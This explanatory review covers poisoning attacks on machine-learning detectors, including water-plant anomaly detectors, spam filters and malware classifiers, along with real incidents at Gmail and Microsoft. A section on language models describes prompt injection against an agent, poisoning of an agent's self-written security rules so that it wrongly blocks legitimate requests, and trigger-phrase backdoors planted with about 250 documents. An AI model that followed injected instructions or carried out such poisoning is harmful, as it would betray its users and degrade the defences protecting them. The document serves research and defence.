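Computers control the pumps and valves in a water-treatment plant based on sensor readings. If an attacker makes a level sensor report that a full tank is nearly empty, the computers keep filling it until it overflows. A detector can flag this because the reported level no longer fits the other readings, such as the flow of water into the tank.

Many such detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar combinations badly. The detector raises an alarm if the largest error across all sensors stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. Because plants change over time, operators retrain the network on recent readings.

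In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder with attacks from SWaT, a dataset recorded at a small but working water-treatment plant in Singapore. The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. The controller and the detector both receive the false readings, and the detector trains only on readings it has not flagged. The attacker succeeds only if the detector accepts the final attack and raises no alarms on normal data.

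The researchers wrote two algorithms for gradual poisoning. The first moves in a straight line from ordinary readings towards the attack, taking the largest step that triggers no alarm and retraining the detector after each step. The second works backwards through training to calculate which change in the poison would most reduce the detector's error on the attack.

Neither algorithm could hide any of the ten attacks at its recorded size. When Kravchik and Shabtai shrank the attacks, four got through, but one of those needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. The other three failed once the detector also monitored two more related sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate because the readings must obey the physics of the plant.

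A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same two algorithms and an attacker with the same powers. This time most of the attacks succeeded:

| SWaT attack | False reading | 2020, recorded size | 2020, reduced size | 2021, straight-line algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tank level rises slowly | Failed | Failed | Succeeded* |
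| 7, 32 | Tank level jumps to very high | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| 16 | Tank level falls slowly | Failed | Succeeded with two sensors, failed with four | Succeeded only with the shortest sequences* |
| 31 | Tank level drops to low | Failed | Needed no poisoning; failed at a lower threshold | Succeeded* |
| 33, 36 | Tank level jumps to high or drops to very low | Failed | Succeeded with two sensors, failed with four | Succeeded with four sensors |
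| 8, 10, 11 | False pressure or flow | Failed | Failed | Not tested |

\* With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, which makes the attack harder.

The 2021 study used a different set of attacks. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones they replaced, so in 2020 the algorithms had to start from an estimate of the true readings, which a real attacker who controls a sensor would know. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues applied the same kinds of falsification to recordings of normal operation, so they had both the true and the false readings. They also left out the three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, two of which were by far the largest, and limited the size of the rest to the width of the sensor's normal range. In 2020, the false tank level in attack 32 was 1.81, on a scale where the highest normal level was 1.

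The later detector was also trained differently. It started from a network trained on all the normal data, and each update combined the new poison with the most recent clean readings. Its final layer could not output values far outside the normal range, which should have made the attack harder.

It isn't clear which of these changes mattered most, because the two set-ups were never run side by side. Smaller attacks can't be the whole explanation, because attacks 33 and 36 failed against four sensors in 2020 even at a quarter of the normal range, then succeeded against the same four sensors in 2021 at the full range. The two papers measure size somewhat differently, but probably not by enough to account for this. Starting from the true readings seems the more likely reason. The 2020 result shows only that two particular algorithms failed under particular conditions, not that the detector is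 safe.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the experiments to two more datasets from water distribution, BATADAL and WADI. At least one of the algorithms succeeded in every configuration they tried on these datasets. Because recorded data can't react to false readings the way a real plant can, they also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose controllers respond to every reading.

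This was considerably harder because the plant reacts to false readings. If the attacker exaggerates the reported flow out of one vessel, for example, the controller partly closes a valve, the levels in two vessels change, and other controllers respond. The poisoning can then cause suspicious readings on sensors the attacker never touched, or shut the plant down before the real attack begins. The attacker needed two more models, one to predict how the plant would react and one to predict when it would shut down.

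With this preparation, all four attacks succeeded, using 4 to 11 poisoning samples each. For three of them, the number of alerts fell from 276, 73 and 133 to zero. For the fourth, it fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help the operator. The preparation is also the main reason to doubt that the attacks would work on real plants. The shutdown predictor used data from 518 to 19,537 simulated cases, depending on the attack, and an attacker could hardly run that many trials on a real plant. They would need a very accurate simulator of their target.

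### What makes a detector harder to move?

More clean training data makes poisoning harder, as the centre-based theory predicts. In the 2020 experiments on artificial signals, the amount of poison an attack needed grew almost in proportion to the training set. Some attacks in the later experiments needed a lot of poison. Each poisoning sample covered 1,000 time steps, and the original training set was as long as ten samples. One large attack took 68 samples, nearly seven times the length of the training set. Kravchik and colleagues doubt that such long campaigns are practical, because natural changes in the plant would interfere with them and a human operator might notice. However, many of the attacks on the water-treatment data needed only one to five samples.

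Links between variables also help, though less than the 2020 study suggested. An additional sensor in a plant can restrict the attacker, because a false tank level must then agree with the flow, the valve and the pump. In the centre-based detector, by contrast, additional dimensions gave the attacker more room when each new request replaced its nearest neighbour. Links over time help too. When the autoencoder processed 30 readings at once instead of two, attack 7 needed 15 poisoning samples instead of one, while the detector's overall accuracy on SWaT fell only slightly. Combining two detectors with different sequence lengths helped even more on artificial signals. An attack that needed eight samples against one detector and five against the other needed 62 against the combination.

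This protection depends on the attacker controlling only one of the linked sensors, as was assumed in all the plant experiments. But according to the 2021 paper, related sensors often share a location and a supplier, so someone who can corrupt one may be able to corrupt the others. An attacker who controls several sensors could keep their false readings consistent.

Attacks were easier to hide when the detector's error on them was small relative to its threshold. Slow changes in a tank level, for example, produced little error even before poisoning, so they were easy to hide at the default threshold of 0.2. That default was about four times as high as necessary, since the operator could have lowered it to 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing any false alarms. For attack 7, every reduction in the threshold increased the amount of poison required, and below a certain level the attack became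 impossible. In the tests on artificial signals, the algorithms could also hide larger changes when the false signal stayed within its normal range than when it left that range.

The attacker's share of the data is harder to compare across these systems, because it means something different in each. The frog-boiling attackers ran 5% to 20% of the machines. The attacker on Abilene controlled one of 12 sites but could send chaff all week. The attacker in a plant controls every reading from one sensor. In *WAPP*, a few crafted requests spoiled a web firewall's rules for one field. An operator can't apply the critical share of about 15% from the web traffic experiments to another detector, because a small share of the total is enough if it affects the part of the model that matters for the attack.

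The attackers in the plant experiments described so far also knew the detector in detail. To test how much this knowledge matters, Kravchik and colleagues in 2022 calculated poison for one autoencoder and used it on other detectors. The poison often still worked when the second detector differed only in its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. The paper reports success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative optimisers, but its table of individual results shows 13 and 9 successes among the 16 cases where the original attack had worked, or 81% and 56%. The poison failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, which has a different structure. However, it reduced that network's error on the attack by a similar amount, so a somewhat larger dose might have succeeded.

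Ideally, operators would know before an attack how much poison their detector can withstand. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) estimated the smallest number of poison samples an attacker should expect to need, and checked the estimates against the numbers required to hide real anomalies in standard test data. The estimates cover three common methods: DBSCAN, which groups dense clusters of points and treats the rest as anomalies; LOF, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours; and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Bhargava also built a defence that looks for the drift caused by the poison. It could detect the attacks, but it made the detectors worse at anomaly detection.

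## How can an attacker steer a detector that learns from labels?

An anomaly detector learns from whatever it accepts, so an attacker only has to stay inside its boundary. A classifier learns from labelled examples, which gives attackers more options. They can send correctly labelled spam full of ordinary words, trick a trusted labeller into mislabelling harmless files, or hide a pattern in correctly labelled files. If the classifier labels its own training data, they can also exploit its mistakes. Researchers have tested most of these attacks with a single poisoned retraining, so there is less evidence about slow campaigns against classifiers than against anomaly detectors.

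### Spam full of ordinary words

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. The score of a word w is

P(w) = (N_S(w)/N_S) / (N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H).

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word w. A word that appears in the same share of spam and legitimate messages scores 0.5, and a word that appears only in spam scores 1. SpamBayes moves the scores of words that are rare in the training data towards a preset value. It then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into a message score between 0 and 1. Messages that score up to 0.15 count as legitimate, those above 0.9 count as spam, and the rest are "unsure".

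The attacker sends spam that contains words from ordinary mail. The recipient correctly labels it as spam, and the score of every word in it rises. Suppose that the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and then receives 101 attack messages that contain all three of these words (the word counts are invented, and the pull towards the preset value is left out):

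| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Less common | 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Rare | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The attack has little effect on common words but outweighs the existing evidence about rare ones. Ordinary mail contains many rare words, such as names and technical terms, so an attack can do a lot of damage even if it makes up a small share of the messages.

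Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and a higher word score never lowers the score of a message. The attacker therefore does best by including as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues put 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups into each attack message and added these messages to 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the spam filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Users who keep finding real mail in the spam folder may switch the filter off, which lets the attacker's advertisements through.

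The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together. An operator who monitored the volume of text instead of the number of messages would almost certainly notice the attack.

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular message will say can use far fewer words. For example, a company that wants to block a competitor's bid can guess the names and products it will mention. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 chosen emails. When they guessed 30% of each email's words, the verdict changed for 60% of the target emails.

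Both attacks cause false alarms. Nelson and colleagues assumed that every attack message would be labelled as spam. They noted that attackers who could get their messages labelled as legitimate, for instance by abusing user reports, might get spam into the inbox.

### Wrong labels from antivirus engines

Many companies treat a file as malware if enough antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a public scanning platform, flag it. Engines often search for fragments of known malware, regardless of what the rest of the file does. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Trust Under Siege* by adding a small, inactive piece of known malware to harmless Android apps. The apps worked as before, and the programs that extract features for malware classifiers ignored the addition. Training a classifier on such an app would therefore pair ordinary, harmless features with the label "malware".

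Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all of them, an average of 13 out of 62 per app. As a control, they also submitted 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the malware fragment, and no engine flagged any. To avoid contaminating public data, they then had the 160 apps deleted and simulated the rest of the attack. The simulation used about 40,000 apps, half of them malware, and a single round of training.

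They first tried to damage the classifier in general by mislabelling 328 harmless apps, or 1% of the training set. The table shows the share of malware that three classifiers detected before and after, with the threshold set to give a fixed false alarm rate:

| Classifier | At 0.1% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.1% → 56.9% | 92.4% → 91.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 85.2% → 83.9% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
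| Neural network | 54.9% → 43.3% | 90.3% → 88.3% |

Lan and colleagues call this denial of service, but at 1% poisoning only the neural network performed much worse, and only at the stricter threshold. Its results at that threshold varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points.

Targeting one app was much easier. Lan and colleagues added five near-copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the linear classifier and the decision trees then flagged the real TikTok every time, and the neural network did so 80% of the time. Detection of other malware barely changed. A stricter threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, helped some classifiers resist the attack. The linear one never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, and the decision trees needed 500 copies before they flagged it every time.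 The copies were lists of features, not working apps, and TikTok was the only target, so it isn't clear how well this would work elsewhere.

The opposite error, in which malware gets the label "harmless", helps attackers more directly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a test of what happens when disguised malware enters the training data. Training on such files is a standard way to make a classifier more robust if the labelling engines recognise them as malware, but it poisons the classifier if the files fool the engines too and are labelled harmless.

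The damage from such labels may appear suddenly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) flipped the labels of some of the 1,134 attacks in a training set to "harmless". The classifier still caught every attack in the test set with 5% or 10% flipped, but missed 38.7% of them with 15% flipped. It was a small classifier designed for a quantum computer, and its accuracy varied a lot between runs even without poisoning, so the exact threshold means little for other detectors. But if the pattern is common, an operator who tests a detector after every update could see no change for a long time and then a sharp drop in detection. False alarms fell as the model shifted towards "harmless", so a rule that stops learning when false alarms rise, like the one proposed for centre-based detectors, would not have caught this attack.

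### Correct labels and a hidden pattern

In the clean-label backdoor attack of Severi and colleagues, the attacker plants the same pattern of feature values in harmless training files and, later, in malware. The attacker wants the poisoned classifier to classify all ordinary files as a clean one would, but to label any malware with the pattern as harmless.

The classifier learns this because every training file with the pattern is harmless, so treating the pattern as a sign of harmless software causes no errors on the training data. When the pattern appears in real malware, this rule still has to outweigh the evidence that the file is malicious. Severi and colleagues describe the poisoned files as a dense cluster in feature space that the classifier adjusts its boundary around. The cluster has more influence if it contains many files, if few other files lie nearby, or if the classifier was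 already unsure about that region.

To find a suitable pattern, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushed a verdict towards "malware" or "harmless". Adding up these estimates over many files shows which features push the classifier towards "harmless" and which don't push it clearly either way. An attacker can use either kind. The researchers used only values that occur in real harmless files, which helps the poisoned files blend in.

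The attack had high success rates in several settings, on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. Some of the simulated attackers had access to only part of the training data or didn't know what type of model they were attacking. Severi and colleagues found the poisoned files hard to filter out because harmless software is so varied.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) developed the idea further and proposed a selective backdoor, intended to protect only chosen malware. Lan and colleagues list 15 poisoning studies on malware classifiers from 2018 to 2025, seven of them clean-label. All seven aim to cause errors on particular files rather than general damage, and five modify real files, not just lists of features.

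A detector with a backdoor can score almost as well in ordinary tests as one without. Ariffin and colleagues planted a backdoor in an intrusion detector by changing the packet timings in some of its stored training examples and labelling those examples harmless. Overall accuracy was 0.9995 without the attack and between 0.9776 and 0.9992 with it. In six of nine measurements, the detector missed 95% to 100% of the attack records that had the chosen timing. The other three can't be used because the researchers' estimation method gave impossible rates above 100%. The attacker in this experiment could edit the stored examples directly, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor.

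### Detectors that learn from their own verdicts

When a detector trains on its own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, one mistake can make it more confident about similar files, which it may then mislabel too.

Suppose that each file has a single score, and that a classifier draws its boundary halfway between the average harmless file and the average malicious one. The 100 harmless files in its training data average 0 and the malware averages 10, so the boundary is at 5. As a precaution, the classifier only gives the label "harmless" to new files that score at least 1 point below the boundary. An attacker with malware that scores 5.4 begins by sending milder malware in batches of ten:

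| Batch | Score of the ten files | Boundary afterwards | Highest score labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.18 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.33 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.47 | 4.47 |

After three batches, the malware that scores 5.4 passes as harmless. The safety margin slowed the attack but didn't stop it, because the margin moved with the boundary. (In practice, honest files would also arrive between batches and slow it further.)

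A detector that learns from its own predictions can fail even without an attacker. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that, after its initial training, learned only from pseudo-labels, which are labels the detector predicts itself. Its performance suddenly collapsed when other researchers tested it on data with a realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps. Alam and colleagues tested several similar methods, including an adaptive random forest that had a false alarm rate of 91.8% on a collection of Windows files. An ordinary random forest that never updated had a rate of 3.5%.

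In tests on one collection of Android apps, the paper's own method, also called ADAPT, required much more confidence to label an app harmless (a starting threshold between 0.96 and 0.98) than to label it malware (between 0.63 and 0.70). The detectors therefore rarely labelled malware as harmless. They labelled harmless apps as malware more often, and this mistake became more common over the years, especially after the fourth year. For one of the three models, the miss rate fell from 42.7% to 22.2%, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%.

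Alam and colleagues justify the low threshold for malware by arguing that developers of harmless apps have no reason to evade detection. But an attacker may want harmless apps to look malicious, as in label spoofing, and a low threshold would make this easier. Alam and colleagues did not test any attack and name targeted poisoning as an open problem.

Stored examples can also carry an error forward. When Ariffin and colleagues flipped every label in their replay buffer, the detector did about as badly as it did with no buffer. The buffer's size made little difference, and even one holding 1% of the training records was enough. The experiment rebuilt the buffer and flipped its labels again after each training round, so it shows what an attacker with continuing access could do. It did not test how long a single error lasts, though in principle one corrupted example could affect every later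 update.

### Language models that remember past attacks

Some newer defences learn by keeping notes instead of retraining a model. A language model reviews past events, writes down what it has learned, and consults these notes later. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked one such defence, called SED. It protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them. SED examines what the agent did and, if it finds harm, writes and stores a security rule.

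Noor and Jiang hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in a simulated workplace chat. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged this harmful. But SED often wrote a rule that treated adding people as unsafe even when an authorised user had asked for it. Across ten runs, the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. In a second set of ten runs, it fell to 52%. Success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100%, and SED still blocked the original attack in all 60 attempts.

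One episode was enough, and more did not broaden the rule. After further harmless use, success recovered to 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this type of attack, distinguishes persistence, where the original poisoned entry stays in memory (as in Noor and Jiang's result), from propagation, where the system copies the poison into new entries.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED's learning process, such as planting false reports of harm and flooding its memory to hide a useful rule, and all five failed. Their successful attack works only if the agent follows the prompt injection. Three of the five models they considered, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted it, so SED had nothing harmful to learn from. But even with no attacker involved, SED sometimes judged legitimate actions harmful, such as adding a colleague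 to a channel, and this could produce the same kind of rule. Testing each new rule on made-up legitimate requests before storing it raised success in the second set of runs from 52% to 88%.

Checking the text of memory entries may not be enough to keep out poisoned ones. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies agents whose memory contains false statements and argues that telling a false statement from a true one usually requires information from outside the text.

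Training a safety filter for a language model can also multiply an attacker's input. *Rapid Poison* (2026) attacks an approach in which a defender collects examples of new attacks, has a language model write variations on them, and trains a filter on the results. An attacker who plants 18 poisoned examples can end up with 54 to 72 of the 6,000 training samples. This is an upper limit, because the language model doesn't always carry the poison over into its variations.

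### Does the number or the share of poisoned samples matter?

Collecting more honest data protects a detector only if an attack's success depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned, rather than the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number mattered for backdoors in language models. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 worked for every size of model, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing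 models with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

For the spam filter, by contrast, the effect depends on the attacker's share of the training mail. If SpamBayes had learned from ten times as much mail with the same mix of words, the attacker would have needed ten times as many messages to produce the same scores. General damage to Lan and colleagues' malware classifiers also seems to depend on the share of wrong labels. In a small version of the experiment, 80 wrong labels among 800 apps reduced the linear classifier's detection rate by 23 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In the large version, 3,287 wrong labels among about 33,000 apps reduced it by 20 points.

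The likely reason is that clean data counteract some attacks but not others. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it gives the model little evidence against the backdoor. But every legitimate email that contains the word "invoice" weakens an attempt to make "invoice" a sign of spam. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simplified model, where each training sample carries information about only one of many features. If there are about as many features as samples, most features receive no poison, and the poisoned ones have few clean samples to offset it. If there are far more samples than features, each feature receives many samples of both kinds and random differences average out.

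By this reasoning, the 250-document result is most relevant to backdoors in malware classifiers and least relevant to attacks that shift a general boundary. The attack on TikTok may be closer to a backdoor, since five copies were enough when few other apps resembled it, but Lan and colleagues did not test whether five would be enough in a larger training set. Even for backdoors, the number 250 shouldn't be applied to detectors. Many detectors are decision trees or small neural networks that learn from lists of features, and an attacker needs files that still run and that someone else will label the way the attacker wants. The language-model experiments also covered only a few simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German.

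### Does it help the attacker to go slowly?

Spreading out an attack on SpamBayes mainly helps the attacker avoid notice and makes little difference to the attack's effect. The filter's scores depend only on how many messages contain each word, so 101 attack messages have the same effect whether they arrive in one day or over ten weekly retrainings, if the filter keeps its old mail. If other mail keeps arriving in the meantime, the attacker needs proportionally more messages.

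An attacker may need fewer poisoned samples to plant a backdoor if the samples are spread out over training. Language models learn in small batches, and in the experiments behind the 250-document result, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained many of them. The paper suggests, but did not test, that a model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone, so an attacker may have to keep supplying poison to keep a backdoor open in a detector that is always learning. If the detector instead trains from scratch on recent data, the backdoor should disappear once the last poisoned file leaves the training window.

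## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have repeatedly tried to poison spam filters and malware detectors in everyday use, and a few succeeded. The known successes caused false alarms, and most of the attackers sent crafted data in sudden, large bursts. None of the public cases described below shows attackers gradually teaching a detector to accept an attack.

### Fake votes in web mail

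Web mail providers learn partly from their users' clicks. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google did this. For each source of mail, such as an internet address or a domain, Google counted spam and legitimate messages and turned the counts into a reputation score. Automatic classifiers judged some of the messages, and users voted on others by clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". The filter immediately labelled mail from sources with a very low reputation as spam. Reputations could change very quickly, so spammers had a good reason to influence the votes.

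Fake votes have a lot of influence because honest users vote only to correct mistakes. Someone who agrees that a message belongs in the spam folder does nothing, and many users hardly ever look there, as Taylor and colleagues note. As an invented example, suppose a spammer sends 10,000 messages that all land in spam folders, and ten honest recipients click "Not Spam" by mistake. If the spammer controls 200 of the other receiving accounts and votes with all of them, 2% of the recipients cast 95% of the votes, and only the automatic verdicts count against the spammer.

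Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found spammers doing this at a large web mail provider. In four months of votes, they found bots using compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which they call a vote gaming attack. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate applies to all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000, so the 1.1 million is better read as an estimate than as a count of proven cases.

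The provider's existing checks were poorly suited to this attack. Earlier clustering methods were designed to find accounts that send spam, but an account can vote without sending anything. The senders' reputations couldn't expose the fraud either, because the fake votes had helped create them. A single fake vote looks like an honest mistake, so Ramachandran and colleagues searched for groups of accounts that behaved alike. They report that this was nearly ten times as effective as the earlier clustering methods.

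The study is strong evidence that spammers corrupted the labels on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much additional spam reached inboxes. Ramachandran and colleagues say the mislabelled messages let spammers' addresses keep sending for longer, as one would expect from a reputation system like Google's.

### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Google later described similar attacks on Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In each, spammers reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups did this regularly, and that skewing was the most common kind of poisoning Google observed.

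He doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through. Gmail's filter combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other components, so an attacker who shifted one of them might not have changed the final verdict. The count also covers only large-scale attempts, so a group that added a few false reports every day might never have appeared in it.

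Bursztein distinguishes skewing, in which attackers try to move a classifier's learned boundary so that their own spam passes, from "feedback weaponization", in which they use reports or ratings against someone else's legitimate content. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. This kind of attack can work even if no model learns anything, because the ratings affect the rankings directly. The two can overlap if a filter also trains on the reports. Mass complaints about a competitor's newsletter could get it blocked and also teach the filter to block similar mail, much like the attack on SpamBayes.

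### Crafted files in antivirus systems

The best-documented successful attack happened at Microsoft. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software started to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. They traced the errors to hundreds of crafted files that had entered Microsoft's automated systems the day before.

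*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) explains what went wrong. Someone inserted fragments of antivirus signatures, the patterns that antivirus engines search for, into clean programs. They uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides the sender's location. Many vendors flagged the files and passed them on to one another. Microsoft's automation classified them as disguised malware and generated a signature from the clean part of the code, so the signature also matched the genuine programs. A partner company that had copied the signature made the same mistake.

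The 2013 case shows that outsiders could change a major commercial detector overnight just by submitting files. It doesn't show how a retrained statistical model would have reacted, because the detector "learned" through a pipeline that wrote signatures from incoming files. Lan and colleagues later exploited much the same weakness to mislead trained classifiers in a label-spoofing experiment.

A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on 29 April and nearly caused another false alarm. The files seemed designed to find weaknesses in the signatures. Two crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, because the laboratory relied on vendors that had shared them. An attacker can therefore contaminate the data used to test detectors as well as the data used to build them.

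Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. A 2015 Reuters story, published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, reported claims by two anonymous former employees that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had secretly caused false alarms at competitors for more than ten years. Kaspersky strongly denied the claims, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Kaspersky also said that an unknown party had manipulated it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam in November 2012.

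Antivirus companies ran at least some tests of this kind to expose copying. In an experiment it publicised in 2010, Kaspersky told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. The chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had experimented with ways to catch rivals that accepted shared verdicts blindly.

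Other vendors saw crafted files too. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that the company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. The waves stopped after AVG introduced special filters and improved its detection engine.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

A later case appears in several databases under the name "VirusTotal Poisoning", but the evidence for it is much weaker. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples to a popular sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code,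 to produce variants of one original file.

Not all of the variants would run, but vendors still classified them as the same ransomware. The US research organisation MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, makes stronger claims: that most of the variants wouldn't run and that they "poisoned the dataset" used by the vendors' models.

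The observations show only that somebody submitted crafted files and that several vendors labeled them ransomware. They don't include a comparison of any model before and after retraining, so we can't tell whether the files changed a verdict on anything else. The label may not even have been wrong, since a detector can reasonably flag a broken copy of ransomware. The person who submitted the files may have wanted to corrupt the vendors' data, or may just have been trying out the tool. The case is best counted as a possible poisoning attempt.

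### Fake activity reported to Microsoft Defender

The case closest to teaching a detector to miss malware again comes from Microsoft. The company trains its models using telemetry, the data that computers running its Defender software send back about the files they encounter. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes fake traffic designed to build up the reputation of a digital certificate quickly. Software publishers sign their programs with such certificates, so a good reputation could make anything signed with the certificate look safer.

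The team noticed that, as a side effect, an unusually high share of the traffic from Windows 8 computers was going unclassified. When they investigated, they also found attacks with unsigned files and attacks at low volume, which they might well have missed if they had relied on the original warning sign. The attackers seemed to have guessed several important features of the models, including time, amount of traffic and the certificate. Microsoft responded by adding models that used other features and removing the fake traffic from the training data.

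In their summary of the talk, Parikh and colleagues say that attackers sent fake telemetry to make a classifier accept malware as harmless. But they also call the activity "suspected tampering", so the attackers' purpose is partly an inference. The slides don't report any malware getting through because of the fake telemetry.

### How common are such attacks?

Attempts were common wherever anyone could send data to a widely used detector. The regular attacks on Gmail and the waves of files sent to AVG are two examples. Batchelder and Jia wrote in 2013 that Microsoft was also receiving thousands of crafted files and suspect telemetry reports every month. Successful attacks are much harder to count, and most of the detailed accounts are years old.

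Incident databases don't show how often this happens either. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 42 case studies in the ATLAS catalogue as of November 2025, but these include researchers' demonstrations as well as criminal attacks. A newer entry from the security company Trend Micro concerns the poisoning of an AI model hosted in the cloud. The company presents it as an example of attackers targeting the infrastructure around AI, which is a different problem from the poisoning of a detector that learns from data outsiders are allowed to send.

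None of the cases above involves a commercial intrusion detector that learns from network traffic, although much of the research on gradual poisoning is about such systems. One likely reason is that evasion takes less effort than poisoning. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against all the antivirus products, and others that disguise malicious documents and offer a warranty that nothing will detect them. One spammer tried to get around Gmail's filter by adding an invisible attachment full of reputable domain names. None of these methods requires waiting for a model to retrain. Real attackers also don't have to keep their changes small, as *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out in a critique of research on evasion, so they can often use a cruder, easier disguise.

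The rewards also differ, because a spammer who shifts a large provider's filter can reach millions of inboxes, while an intrusion detector that has learned one site's traffic protects only that site. Poisoning it makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants that particular target and expects to need long-term access. Such attacks would therefore be rare, but those that did occur could be serious.

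Operators may also miss these attacks. The vote gaming was discovered because many accounts behaved alike, and the ransomware variants because they arrived together and had the same compile time. At Microsoft, even after customers telephoned to complain about their printers, Batchelder needed about six hours to find the cause. A campaign that slowly trains a detector to miss one attack might produce no such clues, and users would not know to complain about a missing alert.

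Even false alarms can be hard to trace to an attacker. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from crafted files was difficult to assess, because antivirus software produces false alarms for many reasons and vendors catch many incidents after only a few customers are affected. When Microsoft searched three months of its records for signs that somebody had used its products to cause harm, it found six suspicious events but could not reach a conclusion about any of them. A company that runs an intrusion detector on one network has far less data to compare and little reason to publish what it finds.

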